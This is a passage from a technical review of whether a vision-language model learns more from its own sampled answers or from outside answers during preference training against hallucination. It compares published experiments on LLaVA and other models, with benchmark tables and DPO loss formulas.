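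The training settings may explain part of the difference. The learning rate started at 0.00002 for SFT and 0.000001 for the DPO stage of the full method, although the DPO stage had about eight times as many updates. In Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment, DPO moved a model much further per token. The two figures are not directly comparable, because that experiment measured divergence on the policy's own answers and used a different model and task. Still, the result suggests that DPO can move a model further than it moved LLaVA-1.5.

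Training can also have a clear effect when the KL divergence is small. Without the SFT stage, the 7-billion-parameter model's HalRate on AMBER still fell from 34.7% to 22.6%. The rejected answers were the model's own, so DPO could make its mistakes less likely even if it did not make GPT-4V's wording more likely. Cover fell from 51.6% to 48.0%, which suggests that HalRate fell partly because the model mentioned fewer objects.

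## What happens when only the source of the answers changes?

If the arguments for on-policy data are right, a model should learn more from its own answers than from equally good answers from other sources. Testing this requires two training runs that differ, as far as possible, only in the source of the answers. Few studies of vision-language models come close to this, and most of those that do used LLaVA-1.5 or its successor, LLaVA-1.6.

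### Why tables of published methods cannot settle the question

Papers often argue for on-policy data with a table that ranks complete methods. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu et al.), for example, lists nine versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. On Object HalBench, 36.7% of answers contained a hallucination after training with POVID, which uses answers with inserted errors, and 14.7% did after RLAIF-V, which samples both answers in each preference pair from the model.

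POVID and RLAIF-V differ in much more than the source of their answers. POVID has 17,000 pairs and needs no judge, while RLAIF-V uses another vision-language model to score answers and repeats the process over several rounds. Other methods in such tables also change the loss. OPA-DPO, for example, adds an image term and an anchor term, as well as an SFT stage. Researchers also train different parts of the network. Nam and Jeong update the image encoder in ViPSy, while Yu and colleagues freeze it. Amirloo and colleagues ran their experiments because most papers on the subject introduce a new dataset and a new training method together, often with a different base model too.

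It is also unclear which methods count as on-policy. Nam and Jeong put OPA-DPO among the methods that sample from the model, and Yu and colleagues also describe it as on-policy, although GPT-4V edits the chosen answers. Moving OPA-DPO to the other group would change what the table seems to show, because it is among the best methods.

The same method can get very different scores in different papers. Yu and colleagues report an answer-level rate of 53.3% for HA-DPO on Object HalBench, while Nam and Jeong report 39.0%. This 14-point gap is larger than the effect Yu and colleagues found when they changed the source of the chosen answers.

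### Changing only the chosen answers

Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in two rounds. In the first round, the chosen answer was the dataset's ground-truth answer, and the rejected answer was a hallucinated one from the model. In the second round, they sampled five new answers to each prompt from the updated model, and a classifier picked one without hallucinations and one with them.

They then repeated the second round with the ground-truth answer in place of the model's own clean answer. The prompts and the rejected answers stayed the same, and both versions used ordinary DPO.

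| Training | Chosen answers in the latest round | Object HalBench, answer level | Object HalBench, object level | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.00% | 16.02% | 2.01 | 61% |
| One round | Ground truth | 48.67% | 14.55% | 2.53 | 50% |
| Two rounds | Ground truth | 24.33% | 7.20% | 2.40 | 48% |
| Two rounds | The model's own | 13.67% | 3.45% | 2.86 | 34% |

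The model's own answers worked better on every measure. Object HalBench has 300 images, so the answer-level rates correspond to 41 hallucinated descriptions with the model's own answers and 73 with the ground truth. A gap this large would be unlikely if it depended only on which images were in the test. The difference on MMHal-Bench, about 33 hallucinated answers against 46 out of 96, is less certain. The paper gives only one result for each version, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

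Ground-truth answers still helped considerably with descriptions. In the second round they cut the answer-level rate by half, about 70% of the reduction that the model's own answers achieved. This result suggests that off-policy training can turn hallucinated outputs into correct ones, which Yu and colleagues call "infeasible". But the rejected answers were still the model's own, so the pairs were only half off-policy.

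The swap probably changed the length and style of the chosen answers as well as their source. Yu and colleagues do not report the length of either set. But they added an SFT term to the first round so that the model would learn the style of the ground-truth answers and write longer responses, which suggests that those answers were longer than LLaVA's. In one of their examples, the model's answer became much longer after the first round, and a second round with ground-truth answers made the answer repetitive.

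A longer description has more chances to go wrong. If each object that a model mentions has an independent 5% chance of being absent, a description with eight objects has a 34% chance of at least one hallucination, and one with 16 objects has a 56% chance. The answer-level rate can therefore rise even if the model is just as accurate about each object. But the object-level rate, which does not automatically rise with length, was also about half as high with the model's own answers, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

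Style can also affect the score on MMHal-Bench, where a language model judges the answers. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) added stock wording and cautious phrases such as "appears to be" to 96 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, without changing the claims (*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*). Three recent AI judges gave the edited answers average scores that were 0.17 to 0.20 higher. The two versions in Yu and colleagues' experiment differed by 0.46, so an effect of this size could account for less than half of that gap.

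Another problem is that the ground-truth pairs contain a text cue. The dataset's answers presumably differ in style from LLaVA's, and the model can learn this difference without using the image. This cue largely disappears when both answers come from LLaVA. On-policy answers may therefore work better partly because the two answers in each pair are more similar in style, and not only because the model was already likely to write them.

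The two versions may also have differed in how much new material they offered. Both rounds appear to use the same collection of prompts, so the version with ground-truth answers probably trained on many chosen answers for a second time, while the model's own answers were new. However, the first round had already made the ground-truth answers more familiar to the model, which should have made them easier to learn from in the second.

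Another experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that a model's own answers can be a poor source. The standard procedure drops a prompt if all five answers contain hallucinations or if none do. When they kept these prompts, they had nearly twice as many pairs, but some chosen answers contained hallucinations and some rejected ones did not. Training on these pairs gave a hallucination rate of 65% on MMHal-Bench, worse than with ground-truth answers (48%) and slightly worse than with no training (61%). On Object HalBench, the unfiltered pairs still did better than the ground-truth answers, with an answer-level hallucination rate of 19.0%.

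### Changing both answers

In ViPSy, the model being trained writes eight descriptions of each image using a text hint about what is visible, and a judge picks a better and a worse one. Nam and Jeong tested having a stronger model write the descriptions instead. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B each time and made the hints by the same procedure. The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-72B by default. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

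| Who wrote both answers | Object HalBench, answer level | Object HalBench, object level | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER HalRate | AMBER Cog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.3 | 25.9 | 7.9 | 36.8 | 4.3 | 25.24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 3.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.6 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 18.5 | 1.8 | 11.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.6 | 15.1 | 5.3 | 24.3 | 2.9 | 15.64 |
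| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.6 | 16.6 | 5.1 | 25.6 | 3.1 | 16.00 |

LLaVA's own descriptions were clearly the best training data for LLaVA, even though the other three models are much stronger. The stronger models' descriptions improved the average by 43% to 65% as much. Nam and Jeong ran the standard version of ViPSy five times, and its answer-level rate on Object HalBench had a standard deviation of about half a point, which is far smaller than the gaps in the table.

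The average in the last column is hard to interpret because it gives equal weight to two rates calculated per answer and three calculated per object mention. The two per-answer rates are much higher than the others and make up 70% of the untrained model's average. The rates also overlap, since one invented object in an AMBER description can raise CHAIR, HalRate and Cog at once.

None of the five rates falls when a model leaves out objects that are in the image. Nam and Jeong do not report AMBER's Cover, so we cannot tell whether LLaVA became more accurate or just mentioned less after training on its own answers. The average also does not measure overall ability. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer and stronger model, averages 9.48 without any extra training, which is worse than LLaVA's 3.72 after ViPSy. But on MMStar, a general test designed so that models must use the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 59.8%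 and the trained LLaVA gets 35.4%.

The source of the answers made less difference on tests that do not require a description. The average over MMStar and two other visual benchmarks was 39.5% before training. Training on LLaVA's own answers raised it to 43.5%, and training on the stronger models' answers raised it to between 41.1% and 42.1%. On MMVP, which has questions about small differences between similar pictures, training on Qwen3-VL-30B's answers gave the same score as training on LLaVA's own.

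Two other results help rule out alternative explanations for the large gap in descriptions. ViPSy makes its hints partly from captions of the image, which LLaVA normally writes itself. When one of the three stronger models wrote the captions but LLaVA still wrote the answers, the average was between 4.26 and 5.12, so using an outside model at this earlier stage did little harm. When LLaVA wrote its answers without any hint, the average was 7.14, still better than when a stronger model wrote them with the hint.

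The experiment does not show whether the chosen or the rejected answer matters more, because both changed at once. If GPT-5 mini writes all eight descriptions, the chosen answer may be in a style that LLaVA would rarely use. The rejected answer will also contain GPT-5 mini's mistakes instead of LLaVA's, so DPO no longer directly lowers the probability of LLaVA's own hallucinations. A strong model might also write eight descriptions with so few errors that the judge has little basis for preferring one over another.

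The judge may have affected the ranking of the outside writers too. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was both the judge and one of the three writers, and its descriptions produced the best result. It might be better at comparing its own answers, or its descriptions might suit LLaVA better. Nam and Jeong tried GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-30B as judges of LLaVA's answers and got very similar results to those with the default judge, but they did not report the same check for answers written by other models.

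The BDHS experiment of Amirloo and colleagues comes closest to testing rejected answers alone, because it kept the chosen answers and replaced GPT-4V's inserted errors with LLaVA-1.6's own text. The results were mixed. LLaVA-1.6 also wrote its errors with most of the image hidden, so the source was not the only thing that changed. None of these studies includes the reverse experiment, which would pair the model's own chosen answers with rejected answers from elsewhere.

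### Two kinds of data with the same labelling rule

Liang and colleagues trained models on both off-policy and on-policy pairs, but they aimed to compare ways of labelling pairs. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features respond to both images and text. The method finds which of these shared features an answer activates, then scores the answer by the share of them that the image also activates. For example, a description that mentions a zebra and a picture that contains one should both activate the zebra feature. The answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one.

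The off-policy pairs came from VLFeedback, where each prompt has four to eight answers from a pool of 12 models. For the on-policy pairs, Liang and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt from the model being trained. In both cases they picked two of the answers at random and labelled them with either the autoencoder score or ratings from an AI judge. The table compares the two sets of results, in percentages.

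| Model | Labels | HalRate, off-policy | HalRate, on-policy | Cover, off-policy | Cover, on-policy | Object HalBench, off-policy | Object HalBench, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Autoencoder | 17.2 | 23.8 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 18.7 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AI judge | 32.7 | 28.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 43.7 | 42.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Autoencoder | 17.9 | 20.9 | 49.6 | 52.4 | 26.7 | 25.3 |
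| LLaVA-1.5-13B | AI judge | 33.6 | 23.0 | 54.8 | 50.8 | 41.3 | 37.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | Autoencoder | 57.4 | 45.4 | 72.5 | 71.1 | 21.0 | 19.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | AI judge | 63.2 | 60.6 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 |

The rows with autoencoder labels are the better comparison of sources, because the scoring rule is the same for both kinds of data. In the other rows, the judge may also have changed, because VLFeedback already had ratings from GPT-4V while the new answers needed new ones.

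With autoencoder labels, off-policy pairs reduced hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-7B more than on-policy pairs did, but they also lowered Cover from 51.8% before training to 48.0%, while on-policy pairs left it almost unchanged. Liang and colleagues identified answer length as a likely reason. In the off-policy pairs for this model, the median difference in length was 52%, and the chosen answer was shorter in 76% of pairs. In the on-policy pairs, the median difference was 14%, and the chosen answer was shorter in 59%. The off-policy pairs therefore taught LLaVA to write less, which reduced both its hallucinations and the number of real objects it mentioned.

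With the AI judge's labels, off-policy pairs instead raised Cover to 54.3%, but the model still hallucinated more than it did after on-policy training. This suggests that using answers from many different models can amplify a bias in the labels, in either direction. If a labelling rule tends to favour short answers, a pool of 12 models provides many short answers to choose from. Two answers from the same model are closer in length, so the same bias has less effect. This explanation is less certain for the AI judge, because Liang and colleagues report lengths only for the autoencoder's pairs.

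For InternVL3-8B, on-policy pairs reduced hallucinations more than off-policy pairs with both kinds of label, and the difference was large with the autoencoder's labels. HalRate fell from 62.4% to 57.4% after off-policy training and to 45.4% after on-policy training, while Cover stayed within about a point of its original value. This is some of the best evidence that the advantage of on-policy data extends beyond LLaVA. The comparison is still indirect, because Liang and colleagues did not design the experiment to match the two sources in length, quality or how much the two answers in a pair differed. They matched the training settings and the pairs only when comparing labelling rules.

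They also compared the two labelling rules on images for which both trained models had mentioned the same real objects. The paper does not include a similar test of off-policy and on-policy training, which would help to show whether LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated less after off-policy training only because it said less.

The random choice of answers may also explain why on-policy training produced smaller gains in this study than in the other two. Two random answers from the same model will often be about equally good, which leaves less for the model to learn from. Yu and colleagues instead had a classifier pick the cleanest and the most clearly hallucinated of five answers, and Nam and Jeong had a judge pick from eight.

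### Offline, online and mixed training

Amirloo and colleagues compared training on fixed preference datasets with training on new answers that LLaVA-1.6-7B generated during training. The online version used only the prompts from a dataset, and LLaVA-1.6-34B judged the 7B model's answers to them. The mixed version used preference pairs from both sources. Higher scores are better on all five measures.

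| Prompts | Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 86.4 | 2.71 | 79.0 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| POVID | Offline | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 40.6 | 73.5 |
| POVID | Online | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.3 | 68.5 |
| POVID | Mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 42.8 | 74.5 |
| RLHF-V | Offline | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 37.2 | 64.3 |
| RLHF-V | Online | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 41.0 | 68.1 |
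| RLHF-V | Mixed | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 41.1 | 67.8 |

(In other tables of the same paper, the untrained model scores 80.9 on LLaVA-Bench, so a difference of about two points on that benchmark may mean little.)

With POVID's prompts, the fixed off-policy pairs did better on POPE, MMHal-Bench and object recall. The errors GPT-4V inserted are close to what POPE tests. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers did not always give as strong a signal about hallucination. Online training hardly changed the scores on POPE and object recall, but it produced more helpful answers and avoided most of the loss on MM-Vet.

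With RLHF-V's prompts, online training did at least as well as training on the human corrections on all five measures, and far better on LLaVA-Bench. Training on the model's own answers gave the same MMHal-Bench score, without the loss of recall and helpfulness that came with the corrections. On the original, text-only version of MMHal-Bench, online training scored slightly lower, at 3.10 against 3.15, although the paper states that it did better on every benchmark in this comparison.

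Mixing offline and online data worked well with POVID, combining the recall and POPE scores of offline training with the helpfulness of online training. Mixing had no clear benefit with RLHF-V, where the offline pairs added little.

Changing the prompts affected the MMHal-Bench score more than switching from offline to online training did on either set of prompts. In both online runs, the same model wrote the answers and the same judge compared them, but the score was 2.94 with POVID's prompts and 3.27 with RLHF-V's. A comparison of on-policy and off-policy data is therefore hard to trust if it also changes the prompts.

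The comparison of offline and online training changes more than the source of the answers. GPT-4V inserted the errors in POVID, and people wrote the original corrections in RLHF-V, while LLaVA-1.6-34B judged the online pairs. The offline pairs come from edits, so their two answers are fairly similar, while the two online answers can differ anywhere. Only the online version used new answers as the model changed. Amirloo and colleagues tuned the training settings for each method separately, which makes the comparison fairer than using the same settings for all.

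Online training also depended on a good judge. When the 7-billion-parameter model compared its own answers, it scored 2.72 on MMHal-Bench with POVID's prompts, about the same as before training. With the 34-billion-parameter model as the judge, it scored 2.94. On held-out VLFeedback pairs, the smaller model agreed with the existing labels 79% of the time and the larger one 91%.

### What text-only studies add

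Research on text-only models has also produced mixed results. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) found that on-policy data was three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The paper explains this by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, the model has not yet learned the preference and benefits from diverse answers, which a fixed dataset can provide. In the second, it has roughly the right preference and benefits more from high-quality answers, which it can now write itself.

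Yu and colleagues trained first on ground-truth answers and then on the model's own, which fits this account. But they did not try the opposite order or two on-policy rounds, so we cannot tell from their results whether the first stage was necessary. ViPSy reduced hallucinations sharply without an off-policy stage, which suggests that LLaVA-1.5 did not need one for image descriptions. A direct test would start on-policy training from several checkpoints of one vision-language model and compare each run with off-policy training from the same checkpoint.

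*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones has relatively little effect. In its analysis, online DPO comes close to SFT on the chosen answers. If this also holds for images, researchers should focus more on the quality of an answer than on its source.

The experiments with images support the first part of this claim. Yu and colleagues got much better results after they removed prompts with no clean answer, even though this nearly halved the data. Amirloo and colleagues found that chosen answers from GPT-4V worked no better than top-ranked answers from the much weaker LLaVA-1.5, so a stronger model does not guarantee better training data.

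The claim about rejected answers is more doubtful for images. In the VaPR experiments, fine-tuning LLaVA on the chosen answers alone lowered its scores, while DPO with carefully matched rejected answers raised them. A rejected answer about an image can show which object the model tends to invent, and a general measure of text quality may not capture this. Vision-language researchers have not yet varied the quality of chosen and rejected answers separately while keeping their source the same.

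Other text-only work also favours on-policy data, including the experiments by Tajwar and colleagues that Song and colleagues cite. The same loss works for images, but the benefit of on-policy data may not be the same size. A text-only model can often distinguish good answers from bad ones by their content and style, but an answer about an image can be fluent, helpful and completely wrong about what the picture shows. Sampling such answers from the model does not correct them.

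### When each source did better

The model's own (on-policy) answers had the clearest advantage in image description, when a reliable judge could choose from several samples. In the two most direct tests, both on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model had written both the better answers it was trained to imitate and the mistaken ones it was trained to avoid. On-policy answers were also the safer choice when the alternative was a dataset that made descriptions shorter or less helpful, as RLHF-V's corrections did.

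Off-policy pairs did better than on-policy pairs when they were built around a specific error that the benchmark tested for, as with POVID and POPE. They also did better when the on-policy pairs had unreliable labels, at least on MMHal-Bench. Off-policy pairs can also contain facts about an image that the model would never produce, however many answers it sampled. In those cases, there is no good on-policy answer to choose.

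There is little evidence for recent models. ViPSy lowered the average hallucination score by 85% for LLaVA-1.5-7B but by only 14% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Nam and Jeong did not repeat the change in answer source on the newer model. InternVL3-8B did better with on-policy pairs in Liang and colleagues' study, but the pairs also differed in ways other than their source.

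## How can outside knowledge be put into answers the model can learn from?

To correct a model's hallucinations, developers can train it on answers from a stronger model or on its own answers. A stronger model can often write a more accurate answer, but in words that the model in training would rarely use. The model's own answers are closer to its usual wording, but the best of them may contain the same error as the worst.

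Suppose the model wrongly mentions a mouse in 90% of its descriptions of the desk photograph. If it writes eight descriptions, there is a 43% chance that all eight mention the mouse, leaving the judge no correct answer to choose. Yu and colleagues point out that judges usually only rank answers against each other, so the preferred answer may still contain hallucinations, which training then reinforces.

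OPA-DPO changes the model so that outside corrections become answers it is likely to give. ViPSy instead gives the model extra information and lets it write the better answer itself.

### Fine-tuning on corrections before DPO

OPA-DPO, whose first three letters stand for "on-policy alignment", has four steps:

1. The model answers 4,800 prompts about images from the RLAIF-V dataset.
2. GPT-4V checks each answer against the image and a ground-truth answer. It scores every sentence from 1 (completely wrong) to 4 (accurate) and edits the faulty ones as little as possible.
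3. SFT trains the model on the ground-truth answers and the edited answers.
4. DPO trains the model further, with the fine-tuned model from step 3 as the new reference model.

The "ground truth" is RLAIF-V's preferred answer, so it also came from a model. The instructions to GPT-4V state that this answer may be incomplete or wrong, and that the image is the main evidence. GPT-4V also labels each error as either a misreading of the image, such as mistaking an apple for a pear, or a language error, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Berlin.

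In an example from Yang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-13B described a photograph of someone playing a video game in a living room. GPT-4V replaced a potted plant in LLaVA's answer with a vase of flowers on the mantelpiece. LLaVA's next sentence also mentioned a vase, and GPT-4V only added that it held flowers, so the edited answer seems to describe two vases. GPT-4V also added a sentence about Christmas decorations that LLaVA had left out. Yang and colleagues note that GPT-4V's feedback on this photograph contains hallucinations.

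SFT can make an unlikely answer likely because its loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)$, does not have DPO's shrinking weight. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls this use of SFT "support expansion", in which outside examples teach a model to produce answers it would not otherwise produce reliably.

### The three parts of the loss

The DPO stage measures implicit rewards against the fine-tuned model, $\pi_{\mathrm{OPA}}$:

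$$r(y,m)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{OPA}}(y\mid x,m)}$$

Let $y_{\mathrm{GT}}$ be the ground-truth answer, $y_{\mathrm{Rev}}$ the edited answer and $y_{\mathrm{Gen}}$ the model's original answer. The damaged image $m'$ is the original with a random 30% of its pixels masked. Leaving aside some weights for individual sentences, the three parts are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LC}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y_{\mathrm{GT}},m)-r(y_{\mathrm{Gen}},m)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_{\mathrm{Rev}},m)-r(y_{\mathrm{Gen}},m)\big)$$

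$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IF}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y_{\mathrm{GT}},m)-r(y_{\mathrm{GT}},m')\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_{\mathrm{Rev}},m)-r(y_{\mathrm{Rev}},m')\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Anc}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y_{\mathrm{GT}},m)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_{\mathrm{Rev}},m)\big)$$

The language correction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LC}}$ is ordinary DPO on two pairs, with the model's original answer as the rejected one in both. The image focus loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IF}}$ compares the original image with the damaged one, as in mDPO. The anchor loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Anc}}$ discourages the model from making either chosen answer less likely than it was after SFT. The total is

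$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LC}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IF}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Anc}}$$

The sentence weights apply to the terms with the edited answer. In the image loss, sentences in which LLaVA misread the image count three times as much as others. The stated aim of the language-loss weights is to emphasise faulty sentences and their corrections, but the published values are 2.5 for accurate sentences and 1 for completely wrong ones, which would do the opposite. Either the table contains a mistake or the weighting does not work as described. The discrepancy matters little for AMBER, where LLaVA-1.5-7B's HalRate rose only from 11.6% to 12.6% when Yang and colleagues removed both kinds of weight.

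The image loss made more difference, as their results for the same model show:

| Version of OPA-DPO | AMBER HalRate | AMBER Cover | Descriptions that repeat without ending | Object HalBench, answer level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.6% | 47.9% | 0.6% | 13.0% |
| No image loss | 15.4% | 50.7% | 15.7% | 14.7% |
| No image or anchor loss | 16.2% | 50.4% | 15.1% | 13.0% |
| Image loss weighted 1.0 instead of 0.2 | 9.3% | 43.5% | 20.8% | 9.7% |

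Without the image loss, nearly one description in six got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence. Giving the image loss too much weight caused even more repetition, although this version had the lowest hallucination rates in the table. Its score on MMHal-Bench also fell from 2.83 to 2.26, so those rates are a misleading measure of its quality.

### Does fine-tuning help DPO, or just help?

The next table separates the SFT and DPO stages. The DPO-only runs start from the original LLaVA-1.5 and presumably use the same three-part loss.

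| Training | HalRate, 7B | Cover, 7B | Object HalBench, answer level, 7B | HalRate, 13B | Cover, 13B | Object HalBench, answer level, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 54.1% | 31.3% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% | 32.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 48.3% | 16.3% |

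Microsoft Research's blog post *OPA-DPO* credits the method's fine-tuning step (SFT) with the greatest effect on performance. The AMBER results for the 13B model fit that claim, but for the 7B model, DPO alone reduced hallucinations slightly more than SFT alone. SFT also raised Cover in both models, so the drop in hallucinations did not come from mentioning fewer objects.

If SFT helps DPO to learn from the corrections, DPO should achieve more after SFT than without it. For the 13B model, DPO lowered HalRate by 8.6 points after SFT and by 4.3 without it. For the 7B model, it lowered HalRate by 11.6 points after SFT and 12.1 without it, so combining SFT and DPO gave almost exactly the sum of their separate improvements. The 7B model's relative reductions support the idea better, because DPO removed half of the hallucinated descriptions that remained after SFT and about a third without SFT.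 On Object HalBench, however, DPO removed 54% of the 7B model's hallucinated answers after SFT and 59% without it.

A test with more data gives the theory some further support. When Yang and colleagues doubled the dataset from 2,400 to 4,800 examples, the 13B model's HalRate fell from 15.7% to 12.8% with the full method but rose from 25.6% to 27.5% with DPO alone.

Much of the gain could come from extra supervised training on better answers. This seems especially likely for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a newer model. Yang and colleagues report that its HalRate was 73.3% before training, 68.3% after DPO alone, 32.7% after SFT alone and 25.0% after both.

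SFT on chosen answers does not always help, though. It lowered LLaVA's scores in the VaPR experiments, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a similar result for a text-only model. SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B made the model worse on every test, while DPO improved it when the same answers were paired with worse ones from a much smaller model. The paper suggests that SFT did harm because the chosen answers were weaker than those the model had already trained on. GPT-4V's corrections may have helped LLaVA because they were better than much of its earlier training data.

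Resetting the reference model may also explain part of the gain. In the earlier example of a 100-token answer, suppose SFT raises the log-probability of the chosen answer from −200 to −60 and leaves that of the rejected answer unchanged. With the original model as the reference, the margin is already 14 and DPO's gradient weight is less than one in a million. Resetting the reference to the fine-tuned model makes the margin zero and the weight 0.5, so DPO can continue training the fine-tuned model and move it further from the original.

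In the ablations, adding DPO after SFT roughly halved the hallucination rates again, so SFT cannot account for the whole improvement. The image and anchor losses are not the main cause either, since the 7B model's HalRate was 16.2% without them, well below the 22.6% for DPO without SFT. But the experiments do not separate the effect of making corrections likely from that of resetting the reference model or training for longer. It would be useful to test two rounds of DPO without SFT, using a new reference model for the second round. Another useful test would be to fine-tune the model on its own clean answers, instead of GPT-4V's edits, before DPO.

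### Letting the model write its own correction

In *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, Zhao and Li (2025) use outside help but have the model being trained write the corrected answer. GPT-4V compares the model's first answer with a ground-truth answer and writes a short hint, for example to look at an object's colour. The model then answers again with the hint in its prompt. The new answer becomes the chosen one, and the first becomes the rejected one.

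Zhao and Li used 4,000 examples from RLAIF-V. LLaVA-1.5-7B's HalRate on AMBER was 10.5% after training with GPT-4V's hints and 14.5% without hints. Hints from Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, worked almost as well, with a rate of 11.0%. Zhao and Li warn that vague hints may help little, but they varied only which model wrote the hints, not how specific the hints were.

Using the ground-truth answer as the chosen one gave a HalRate of 16.1%, worse than without hints. This also supports using the model's own answers, although the method has two extra loss terms, one of which is an anchor on the ground truth.

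### How ViPSy builds and uses its cue

ViPSy also gives the model help that it later removes, but the help is a list of objects and details in the image, which the method calls a cue. Unlike GPT-4V's hints, the cue does not require a ground-truth answer. For the desk photograph, the process might go like this:

1. The model in training writes eight captions. All of them mention the laptop and the green lamp, seven mention a mouse, and one mentions a notebook instead.
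2. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator, draws a picture from each caption.
3. Qwen2.5-VL-72B compares each drawing with the photograph and lists what clearly appears in both. The laptop and the lamp are on every list, and the notebook is on one. The mouse is on none, because the photograph does not contain it.
4. The same judge merges the eight lists into one cue, which might be "a laptop, a green lamp and a notebook on a desk".
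5. The model writes eight new descriptions of the photograph with the cue in its prompt.
6. The judge chooses the description that the photograph supports best and rejects the one it supports least. Its instructions are to reject a plausible but unsupported description rather than a short or generic one.
7. DPO trains the model on this pair, with the original prompt and photograph but without the cue.

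Nam and Jeong used 7,000 pairs based on images from Visual Genome and trained for one pass through the data with the ordinary DPO loss. In one pair, the chosen description correctly places a bicycle near the left. The rejected description places it on the right and adds a second bicycle, although the model had the same cue for both descriptions.

The process is better at leaving out imaginary objects than at finding overlooked ones. If no caption had mentioned the notebook, it could have entered the cue only if the image generator happened to draw one. Even an object that was on one list might be dropped in the merging, because the instructions call for content that the comparisons support but don't specify how many lists must include it.

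### How much does the cue add?

Nam and Jeong compared several ways of making the cue for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The judge always compared the photograph with altered or generated images. The last column is the average of the five hallucination rates from the previous section. Lower is better throughout.

| Source of the cue | Object HalBench, answer level | AMBER HalRate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 25.24% |
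| No cue | 7.6% | 19.7% | 7.14% |
| Shifted copies of the photograph | 5.3% | 12.5% | 5.10% |
| Crops of the photograph | 5.0% | 11.8% | 4.76% |
| Frames from a generated video | 4.3% | 11.5% | 4.46% |
| Drawings based on captions | 4.0% | 9.6% | 3.72% |

About 84% of the improvement in the average came from sampling eight descriptions and having a strong judge pick two, without a cue. But the cue still cut HalRate on AMBER from 19.7% to 9.6%.

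Crops provided about 70% of the cue's benefit, so generating new images may not be essential. HalRate differed by 2.2 points between crops and drawings, while the standard deviation across five runs of the standard method was 1.5 points. Cues from crops also do not depend on the model's captions, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from a strong judge listing what it sees. Nam and Jeong did not test the simplest version, in which the judge lists the objects in the original photograph without a second image.

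Whether there was a cue mattered more than the choice of captioner (covered in the previous section) or image generator. With three other image generators, the average ranged from 3.86% to 4.50%.

### Is an answer written with a cue still on-policy?

Nam and Jeong describe the resulting answers as close to what the model would normally write, and Zhao and Li call theirs fully on-policy. In both methods the model did write the answers, but with extra information in its prompt, and DPO then scores them without it. For a cue $c$, the difference is

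$$\log\pi(y\mid x,m,c)-\log\pi(y\mid x,m)$$

If the cue raises the probability of "notebook" from 10% to 70% and leaves the probabilities of the answer's other words unchanged, the answer's log-probability rises by $\log 7$, or about 1.9. Even if the original probability were one in a thousand, the increase would be only 6.6, far less than the gap of 140 between the two 100-token answers compared earlier. The cue can therefore introduce a correct word that the model rarely uses while keeping the rest of the answer in the model's own style.

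The cue also makes useful pairs more common. If each description has a 10% chance of saying "notebook", there is a 57% chance that a set of eight includes both correct and incorrect descriptions. If each has a 70% chance, the chance of a mixed set rises to 94%. But a cue that raised the chance for each description to 99% would be too effective, because all eight would mention the notebook 92% of the time, and comparing them would then teach the model nothing about that object.

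Zhao and Li argue that hints improve learning by widening the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected answers. Their derivation uses the chosen answer's probability with the hint in the prompt, while their DPO loss uses its probability without the hint. The DPO margin starts at zero in any case, so the derivation does not prove that their training has a stronger signal. A simpler explanation for their results is that the hints led to more accurate chosen answers.

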